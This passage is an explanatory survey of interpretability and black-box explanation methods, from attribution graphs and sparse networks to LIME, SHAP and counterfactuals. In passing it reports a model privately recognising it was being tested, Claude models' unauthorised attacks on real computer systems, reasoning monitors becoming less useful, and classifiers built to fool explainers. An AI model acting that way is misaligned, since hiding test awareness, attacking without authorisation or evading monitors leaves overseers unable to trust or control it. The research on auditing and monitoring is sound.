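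The network avoids this problem by using several values of *w* at once. If a second hand turns five times as fast and the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2, the best wrong answer gets 1 and the right answer's neighbours get 0. Nanda's team tested this account by ablation. Removing the activity belonging to the few values of *w* in their account ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

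Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, lists this study among earlier attempts at full understanding, but thinks the field is still far from fully understanding some much smaller networks. AlgZoo is the Alignment Research Center's collection of such networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some have learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers have also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 weights, which has 16 hidden units and takes lists of ten numbers, but they have not succeeded. The mole classifier has nearly 60,000 times as many weights as that network.

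Hilton sets an unusually strict standard, which is that an explanation should predict a network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, rather than by running it on examples and counting the mistakes. The four-row trace of the exactly-one network does this perfectly, because it covers every input. A network that takes lists of real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can trace them all. Without any analysis, a person might predict that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time, which is an explanation in Hilton's sense but a very poor one. A good explanation should get as close to the true accuracy as random testing would with the same amount of computing. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to achieve this for the network with 432 weights.

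Full understanding also requires accounting for the surprise that remains after an explanation. Hilton measures this surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. Suppose that, even after the explanation, the network's accuracy is as surprising as correctly calling ten tosses in a row. If training in effect picked the best of about a thousand candidates, we should expect that much luck, and nothing remains to explain. If training in effect selected from fewer candidates, the explanation has missed something.

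Most people who want an explanation do not need one that meets such a strict standard. The standard matters more for failures so rare that random testing would probably miss them. Hilton mentions estimating low probabilities as one use.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers who study large language models accept partial explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic's researchers can read but its customers cannot.

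Single units in such a model often seem to have several unrelated functions, so the team trained a second network to reproduce the units' activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme. The second network never matches the original exactly, so the team adds "error nodes" to make up the difference on each prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out.

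The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to turn this into a diagram, which Anthropic calls an attribution graph. Each node is a feature, and each arrow shows how one feature influences another for a single prompt. The researchers prune weak nodes and arrows and manually group features with similar meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have found the state first and then the capital. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

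The graph describes the second network, so it only suggests how the original works. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression alone, because almost any damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few kinds of damage would make it say "Sacramento".

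When the researchers intervene on the model, they hold activity at fixed values up to a chosen layer. The effects before that layer match the graph automatically, so their agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

The method also revealed steps that did not appear in the model's text. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and changing them there altered the ending. The team found such early activity in about half of the poems it examined.

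In another prompt, the user asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, but the graph indicated that it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One reason is that the method takes as given the model's attention, the operation that moves information from one position in a text to another. For example, a graph can show what the model did with the user's 4, but not why it drew on the 4 in the first place.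 On many prompts that is the main thing to explain. A later extension of the method also traces attention.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each unit has fewer connections to trace.

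For each of several simple tasks, the team removed as much of the network as it could while preserving the network's ability to do the task, and called what was left a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. When the team instead deleted the circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task was severely damaged. This deletion test matters because the rest of a network may be able to do the task without the circuit, as with the spare unit in the tiny network. Tracing the circuit would then explain only one of the ways the network does the task.

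These models are of limited use if people keep using ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert one model's activity into the other's. They trained the pair so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other. An experimenter could then look for a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one.

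*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights in sparse networks have meanings. In an ordinary network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The study applied two complementary checks to weights from two sparse models, one trained on computer code and one on simple stories, and from two ordinary models, one trained on simple stories and the other the language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary ones.

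Demichelis's complaint that nobody knows what a single number in a network means therefore does not apply to every network. But a list of what each weight does could be about as unwieldy as Borges's map.

### Features or neurons

The features in an attribution graph depend on the second network that found them, and several researchers now doubt that such networks pick out the right parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders, a common kind of feature-finding network, on practical tasks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on them.

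Researchers used feature-finding networks mainly because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same unit. If so, researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can trace anything. For example, a well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread this evidence, including some of Cammarata's own. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to make sense. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the units in that layer were then easy to interpret. The new network had no more units than the old one, so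 if a shortage of units had caused the confusion, the confusion should have persisted.

Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of units passed even the most generous measure of interpretability. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of its units have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The audits count a unit's positive and negative activity separately. Many jobs that seem unrelated are connected by how the unit developed. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

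The retrained image network is strong evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The figures for language models are weaker evidence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity the auditor includes and what counts as one job. An auditor can also easily think of a link between two things after seeing that the same unit responds to both.

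A label for a unit is more convincing if it has a practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single units as detectors of harmful text. The units generally outperformed searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Boosting or suppressing units changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.

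Shone and Dunlap also looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An examiner who only asked such a model questions might conclude that the training had worked, so access to the units was useful even without a complete account of the model.

### Translating activity into text

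Some newer tools are meant to describe a model's internal activity in words without tracing it. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates how a small change in the activity at a middle layer would affect later output, and uses this to list the concepts that the layer represents. In the Dallas example, a good lens should list Texas. The original lens averages its estimates over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters, making a separate estimate for each, and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

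Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model they are studying. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one point and writes a description of it. The second estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

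The researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had recognized it was being tested, although its text did not mention this. The researchers had to confirm the findings by independent methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and it does not penalize the pair for a false phrase that the second copy ignores. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

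Even a true description shows only what information is present. To learn whether the model's answer depends on that information, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, as the Anthropic team did when it replaced Texas with California.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who led the work on attribution graphs, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. For years the team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

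Explaining these models is urgent partly because newer ones can do more reasoning without writing it down, and people have monitored language models largely by reading the reasoning they write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents, such as its models' unauthorised attacks on real computer systems, and investigators often want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted.

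Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

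## Explaining models that are hidden but determinate

Someone testing a sealed circuit or a secret score such as COMPAS cannot look inside, but can count on the same response to the same input in the same state. This is also true of a learned classifier that a company offers only through queries, such as a service that labels photographs of moles but keeps its weights private. As long as the company does not replace the model, each answer remains valid evidence of how the model responds to that input.

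As with Kalman's circuits, such facts describe behaviour but do not determine the parts that produce it. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a closed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, in which three gears or five can produce exactly the same motion. A record of the motion can still rule out some mechanisms. If the wheel responds only to the crank's current motion, the box probably has no flywheel.

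### The cost of a complete record

Suppose a lender's model takes 20 yes-or-no answers and keeps no memory of earlier applicants. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. An auditor submitting a thousand a second could test them all in under 18 minutes, and would then know everything about how the model behaves. With 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ possible applications, and testing them all at that rate would take about three billion times the age of the universe.

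Knowing something about the formula can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If the auditor knows that the model adds a fixed number of points for each "yes", 21 queries are enough for 20 questions: one application with every answer "no", and 20 with a single "yes", each to a different question. But if the lender also subtracts 50 points from anyone who answers "yes" to both question 3 and question 17, the auditor would miss the penalty, because none of the 21 applications contains both answers. Checking every pair takes another 190 queries, and every group of three takes 1,140 more.

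An auditor who knows little about a large model therefore has to generalise from a sample of its answers.

### Fitting a line near one point

One way to generalise is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box and that people can read in its place. A surrogate for the whole model may be too crude or too complicated to help, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting one to the model's behaviour near a single input. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means it works on any model that can be queried.

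Suppose the black box multiplies two numbers, *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, and a tester who does not know this wants to explain why it gives 6 at the point (2, 3). The tester tries nearby points. At (2.1, 3) the output is 6.3, and at (2, 3.1) it is 6.2. Near this point, then, the output rises by 3 for each unit of *x*₁ and by 2 for each unit of *x*₂, and a line fitted to many such queries comes out as

*g* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 6.

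At (2.1, 3.1) the line gives 6.5 and the black box gives 6.51. At (10, 10) the line gives 44 and the black box gives 100.

Changing single pixels of a photograph would tell a person very little, so for images LIME works with patches of similar pixels. A program makes many copies of the photograph, greys out random patches in each, and asks the model to classify them. It gives more weight to copies that keep most of the original. Then it picks a handful of patches and fits a line that predicts the model's output from which of them are present. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

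*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating *f*, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they could read, each of which used at most ten words to judge any product review. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw which patches of the photographs the classifier had relied on, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

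This is good evidence that LIME can expose a flaw that occupies a region of the picture, but LIME cannot expose every kind of flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of patches will explain the label, because the tone is in every patch.

In another test, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right about 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed many of these words and trained a second version, which did worse on the held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. Most of the people recruited online to compare explanations of the two versions picked the second as the better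 one, even though it had the lower score on the held-out posts.

LIME chooses its queries at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same answer from a determinate model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More queries reduce the uncertainty, but large inputs need a great many. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, an article from the research lab of the French data protection authority, warn that with one dimension for every pixel, even a straight-line fit becomes unstable and takes a lot of computation. Using patches eases this problem by reducing the number of dimensions, but LIME then misses anything smaller than a patch.

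### Dividing the credit

Another approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs and the payout is its output. The tester starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes. That change can depend on the order of switching, so the tester averages each input's credit over all possible orders.

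Take the multiplying box again, with a baseline of (0, 0). If *x*₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 when *x*₁ becomes 2, and jumps to 6 when *x*₂ becomes 3, so *x*₂ gets all the credit. If *x*₂ changes first, *x*₁ gets all of it. On average each input gets 3. For *M* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values.

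In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into SHAP, a widely used method. They proved that among explanations that give each input a credit and add the credits up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must sum to the difference between the output and the baseline. An absent input must get no credit. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its credit must not fall.

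SHAP normally compares an input with the average over the data rather than with a fixed baseline such as zero. The linear model of used-car prices subtracts 0.1 for each kilometre driven. Suppose the average car has gone 100,000 kilometres. For a car that has gone 60,000, SHAP attributes +4,000 to distance, because the car's predicted price is that much above the average car's.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every combination of present and absent inputs, which is 1,048,576 combinations for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee therefore also devised a method that samples combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the fitted model gives the Shapley values.

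The local line gave the multiplying box slopes of 3 and 2, and the Shapley values are 3 and 3. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Other reasonable methods give other numbers:

| What the tester asks about the output at (2, 3) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **How fast does it rise as each input rises?** | 3 | 2 |
| **How much credit does each input get, starting from (0, 0)?** | 3 | 3 |
| **How much credit does each input get, starting from (1, 1)?** | 2 | 3 |
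| **How much does it drop if one input becomes 0?** | 6 | 6 |

Someone deciding which input to raise slightly needs the slopes, which are larger for *x*₁. Explaining why the output is 6 when a typical case gives 1 requires the credits from (1, 1), which are larger for *x*₂.

Disagreements of this kind are common in practice, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains why they occur. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear model to the black box and differ only in which inputs they fit it to and how they measure its error. It also proves that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the black box is as simple as the explanation. Practitioners often choose between conflicting explanations by personal preference. The paper advises them to decide first which range of inputs they care about,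 which resolves much of the conflict.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

A person refused a loan may not care about slopes or credits. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling applicants what would have had to be different. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A counterfactual explanation like this gives the values that led to the decision and a second set, ideally as close as possible to the first, that would have led to a different decision.

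To find a counterfactual, a program queries the model with altered versions of the application and keeps the approved version closest to the original. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score *x*₁ · *x*₂ is at least 8. An applicant at (2, 3) could raise *x*₂ to 4, *x*₁ to about 2.67, or both, to about 2.42 and 3.31. The last option is the smallest change overall. But if *x*₁ is the number of years at the same address, the applicant can raise it only by waiting. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one is not always the most useful.

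They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. None of these purposes requires a company to reveal how its model works, which matters because companies want to protect trade secrets and prevent applicants from gaming the system.

A counterfactual describes the model with all other inputs held constant, but in practice other inputs usually change too. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may lose points for having a new employer. Because the model is determinate, the lender can check this with a single query that includes the new income and the new job. The result holds for as long as the lender keeps the same model.

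### A theory of one black box

People use all these methods to answer one question at a time, and usually discard the queries afterwards. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose keeping them. Developers, customers and auditors often probe the same model in similar ways. They would waste less effort and contradict each other less if they shared one permanent record and one readable model that agreed with it.

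The proposal rests on constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. On this view, scientists who accept a theory commit to using it and believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with everything observable. They need not believe what it says about things nobody can observe. This suits a hidden model well, because a tester who sees only the model's answers has no evidence about its weights.

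Müller and colleagues turn the idea into requirements. Someone must keep a record of the model's inputs and outputs, choose a family of readable surrogates, and maintain one that agrees with every entry in the record. When a new entry contradicts the surrogate, a published procedure must repair it. The documentation must let outsiders check all of this. Ordinary surrogates do not have to meet this standard, because their makers accept some errors even on inputs they have already tried.

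The team ran a trial on measurements of abalone, a shellfish whose age matters to harvesters. A small neural network used seven measurements to sort the animals into three classes. For each animal, LIME picked out up to three measurements that had most influenced the network's classification. A program then placed the animal in a "box", a range of values for those measurements that carries a single label. If an animal fell outside every suitable box, the program stretched one or made a new one. If it fell into a box with the wrong label, the program dissolved that box and reassigned its animals.

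After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had only 20 boxes and agreed with the network about every animal. The program repairs the boxes until they agree with the network, so the number of repairs is better evidence than the final agreement. Only 187 animals, or 4.5 per cent, required a repair, so the existing boxes already fitted nearly all the animals when they arrived.

However, the method needs many queries. LIME made 5,000 for each animal, or nearly 21 million in all. Nobody knows which measurements to look at for a new animal until LIME has queried the network about it, so a person cannot predict the network's answer from the boxes alone. The boxes also describe the network rather than the shellfish, and the network was right about only 64 per cent of the animals its makers used to check it.

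The approach depends on determinateness. If the network gave the same animal different labels on different days, no set of boxes could match the whole record. Müller and colleagues also assume that nobody retrains the model. Testers would have to build a new theory for a new version, although they could reuse the old inputs.

### Rudin's objection and the COMPAS score

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin called on people to stop explaining black boxes after the fact when decisions have high stakes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) quotes her paper's warning that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". A surrogate that always agreed with the original model could replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about those cases, and the person reading it may not know which they are. Rudin would rather have courts and hospitals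 use models simple enough to read.

One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a way that ProPublica's model did not capture, and that the apparent effect of race could have come from the poor fit.

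A small invented example shows how this can happen. A secret score ignores race and gives 8 points at age 20, and 2 points at ages 30 and 40. An analyst has records for people aged 20 and 40 from one racial group and people aged 30 from another. The surrogate

score = 11 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for the first group

fits every record exactly, and would pass Müller and colleagues' test of adequacy. It is still false, because the score adds nothing for race.

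A query about a 30-year-old from the first group would expose the error, because the surrogate predicts 5 points and the real score is 2. But ProPublica could not submit its own cases to COMPAS and had only the records of people already scored. Rudin's criticism is therefore strongest when outsiders must rely on whatever records they can get instead of choosing their own queries.

Defenders of surrogates also reply that surrogates work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Rudin disputes that readable models are generally less accurate on data such as criminal records. Where Rudin is right, a court choosing a new system has little reason to buy a secret one. But a defendant already scored by a secret system may have no better option than to probe it.

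### Models built to mislead

Everything so far assumes that the company did not design its model with the explanation in mind. Günther and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by Dylan Slack and others, who built classifiers to deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model with artificial inputs, which often combine values that no real person would have. The classifiers detected these inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations pointed to that rule even though the classifiers discriminated by race on realistic inputs.

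The trick works because SHAP depends on how a model treats impossible inputs as well as possible ones. Suppose a form records height in both centimetres and inches. One model uses only the centimetres and another only the inches, and they give every real person the same answer. SHAP gives all the credit to centimetres in the first model and to inches in the second because it evaluates the models on inputs where the two heights don't match, so a developer can change the explanation without changing any real decision.

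Berkouk and colleagues describe an experiment on images with a similar result. After changes too small to see, the network still labeled the images correctly, but the explanation highlighted pixels that had little to do with the label.

An auditor can expose the classifiers in the Slack experiments by sending realistic inputs. Two ordinary applications that differ only in race would have been enough, because both would have triggered the discriminating rule. This works when the auditor knows what to look for and can make the inputs convincing. But a developer can also plant a behaviour that appears only for inputs so unusual that no realistic number of queries will find it.

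### What an explanation can guarantee

Some recent theorems show that explanations can fail even when everyone is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that divide credit for a model's output among its inputs and meet two conditions: the credits add up to the output's change from the baseline, and the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. SHAP meets both. For even moderately rich models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as how the output will respond to a small change in an input.

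A model with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0, the input must be credited with the whole change in output. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 6 as the input goes from 0 to 2, while another's rises from 0 to 10 and then falls to 6 over the same range. At an input of 2, the credit is 6 in both models. Raising the input a little further would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's, so the credit doesn't show which way the output would move.

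One more query, at an input of 2.1, would tell the two models apart. The steady model gives 6.3, and the other gives 5.6 if it keeps falling at the same rate. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complex method of dividing credit.

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation of one answer reveals about a model's other answers. They call it informative if it rules out some pattern of answers that the original answer left open. Whether it does so depends on what the user already knows about the model:

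| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| **Slopes at one point** | Any smooth function | The slopes are limited and change only gradually |
| **SHAP credits** | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| **A counterfactual that may not be the nearest** | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |

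For example, an applicant may learn that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. If the lender's decision tree can have any number of branches, it might still refuse someone with £45,001. If the tree is known to be shallow, it can contain only a limited number of such exceptions. The results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting thousands of them does not help.

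Two kinds of explanation can tell a loan applicant how the model treats inputs nobody has tried. If the lender guarantees that £45,000 is the *nearest* successful change, the applicant knows that every smaller change would fail. Likewise, a rule such as "everyone with these answers gets the loan" is informative if it has no exceptions, but not if it holds for only 99 per cent of such people, because any particular person might be an exception. Both explanations therefore depend on a guarantee about untried inputs, which programs that search for counterfactuals seldom provide in practice.

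These theorems use a very strict standard, counting only what a user can conclude with certainty. By that standard, a million ordinary queries to an arbitrarily complicated model also reveal nothing about its next answer, though people routinely learn from samples. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work, and their results cover tabular data, not text or language models. They accept that the explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, but they are concerned about courts, lenders and hospitals, where people treat an explanation as a reliable account of what the model would do in other cases.

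### Whether auditors need to see inside

If queries can miss so much, an auditor might reasonably demand the weights. Companies resist this for the reasons Wachter and colleagues gave. Müller and colleagues designed their shared record for auditors who can only query the model. These auditors need steady access to one fixed version of the model and permission to store its answers. Müller and colleagues concede that the record cannot make up for missing access or override privacy rules about what auditors may keep.

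The simplest argument for inside access is that it saves work. Berkouk and colleagues distinguish methods that treat a model as a black box from those that use its internals, and give the example of a network that detects the digit 0 in images of 784 pixels. Someone with the weights can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every pixel in one pass through the network, while someone without them needs at least 785 queries to estimate those slopes. But according to Günther and colleagues' theorems, exact slopes are no more informative than good estimates, so inside access mostly just saves computation here.

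Inside access is more useful for establishing the background facts that those theorems require. An auditor who can see a lender's decision tree can count its levels, and knowing the depth makes the tree's counterfactuals informative. The lender could instead disclose the depth and keep the tree secret, which would protect most of its design. Applicants would then have to trust the lender about the depth, unless an auditor had checked it.

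The gearbox in *Gears vs Behavior* suggests another reason to look inside. It might have a switch on top that disconnects the gears. If nobody has ever flipped the switch, a million turns of the crank would not reveal what it does, but a glance inside would. In a comparable case, Shone and Dunlap found signs of hidden knowledge in models trained to forget it.

Looking inside a neural network, however, reveals far less than looking inside a gearbox. With today's interpretability tools, an auditor who has a large network's weights gets better ideas about what to test but seldom gets a guarantee.

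Who has access to the model's internals also matters. Berkouk and colleagues complain that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce its findings about the internals of a Claude model, because the company had not released the model. If only the developer can check an explanation, a customer has to rely on the developer's honesty, as in the Slack experiments.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Two queries can prove that a lender's model treated one applicant differently because of race. To prove that the model will never do this to any applicant, the auditor must either test every possible application or reason from the model's internals. Such a proof is easy for a decision tree that uses neither race nor any proxy for it, but may currently be impossible for a large neural network.

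An auditor who has inspected the weights must still confirm that the company is using the same model to serve its customers. Because the model is determinate, the auditor can check this by sending the public service a few hundred inputs and comparing its answers with those of the inspected copy. If the arithmetic is the same on both machines, a single difference proves that the company is running something else. Complete agreement is evidence that the models are identical but, as Moore's theorem implies, cannot prove it.

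## Explaining models that are readable but indeterminate

If a model samples its answers, two identical copies can answer the same question differently, so a difference between two answers would not prove that they came from different models. An auditor with the weights would face the same problem.

A radioactive source with a counter is the simplest case. If the counter averages two clicks a second, a physicist can calculate that the next second has a 13.5 per cent chance of no clicks and about a 5 per cent chance of five or more. The isotope's half-life explains why the average falls over the months. But on the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing in the set-up determines when the next click will come.

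*Building the Observer into the System* raises a doubt about calling even this box readable. It cites the physicist Niels Bohr's point that people can observe a quantum system only through large instruments, and cannot sharply separate the system's behaviour from its interaction with those instruments. The box still counts as readable here because a physicist can inspect every part that the description mentions.

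Learned models are indeterminate because their designers added a random-number generator. Language models use one to choose tokens. Many image generators start from a grid of random numbers, and a network turns it into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. Some add fresh noise along the way, but in others every step after the starting grid is determinate. Engineers also often train networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units so that the network does not rely on any one of them. They normally turn dropout off when training ends, but some leave it on, run the network several times on the same input, and treat the spread of the outputs as a sign of the network's uncertainty.

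The exactly-one network outputs *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. When both inputs are on, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the output without dropout is 0. If dropout switches each unit off with a probability of one half, the output is 0 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time. A reader can work out these probabilities from the weights, but can't predict which output the next run will give.

### From scores to a draw

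A language model's network gives every possible next token a score. The program around it turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, exp raises the number 2.718… to the given power, and the sum covers all the tokens. *T* is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. With only three tokens, scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

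| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| **1** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| **2** | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while raising it evens out the probabilities. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so programs pick the highest-scoring token at that setting. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the table unchanged.

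To choose a token, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the most likely token if the number is below 0.67, the second most likely if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the least likely if it is higher.

The box divides into a determinate part, which computes the probabilities, and a random draw. Researchers can trace the determinate part with the methods that work on models that do not sample. If they delete a unit and the last token's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.30, they have measured the unit's effect in two runs, without drawing any tokens. The draw contains nothing comparable to trace, because the probabilities and the rule for using them fully describe it.

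Those probabilities depend on the temperature as well as the weights. Many programs also drop the least likely tokens before drawing one. A common rule keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the example, this rule keeps all three tokens at a temperature of 1 but removes the last one at 0.5. An auditor who downloads a model therefore also needs its settings, since a reply that is rare under one setting may be impossible under another.

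### Why long answers are harder

The explanation could stop there for a one-token answer, but in a longer answer each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next calculation. If the most probable token has a 99 per cent chance at every step, a 1,000-token answer made up entirely of the most probable tokens would appear only about once in 23,000 runs. Nearly every answer would therefore include at least one less probable token.

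Choosing a different token usually changes only the wording of an answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the choices that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks, always taking the most probable token. Then, at each token in an answer, they tried every alternative with at least a 5 per cent chance, had the model finish the answer from there 30 times, and recorded the outcomes.

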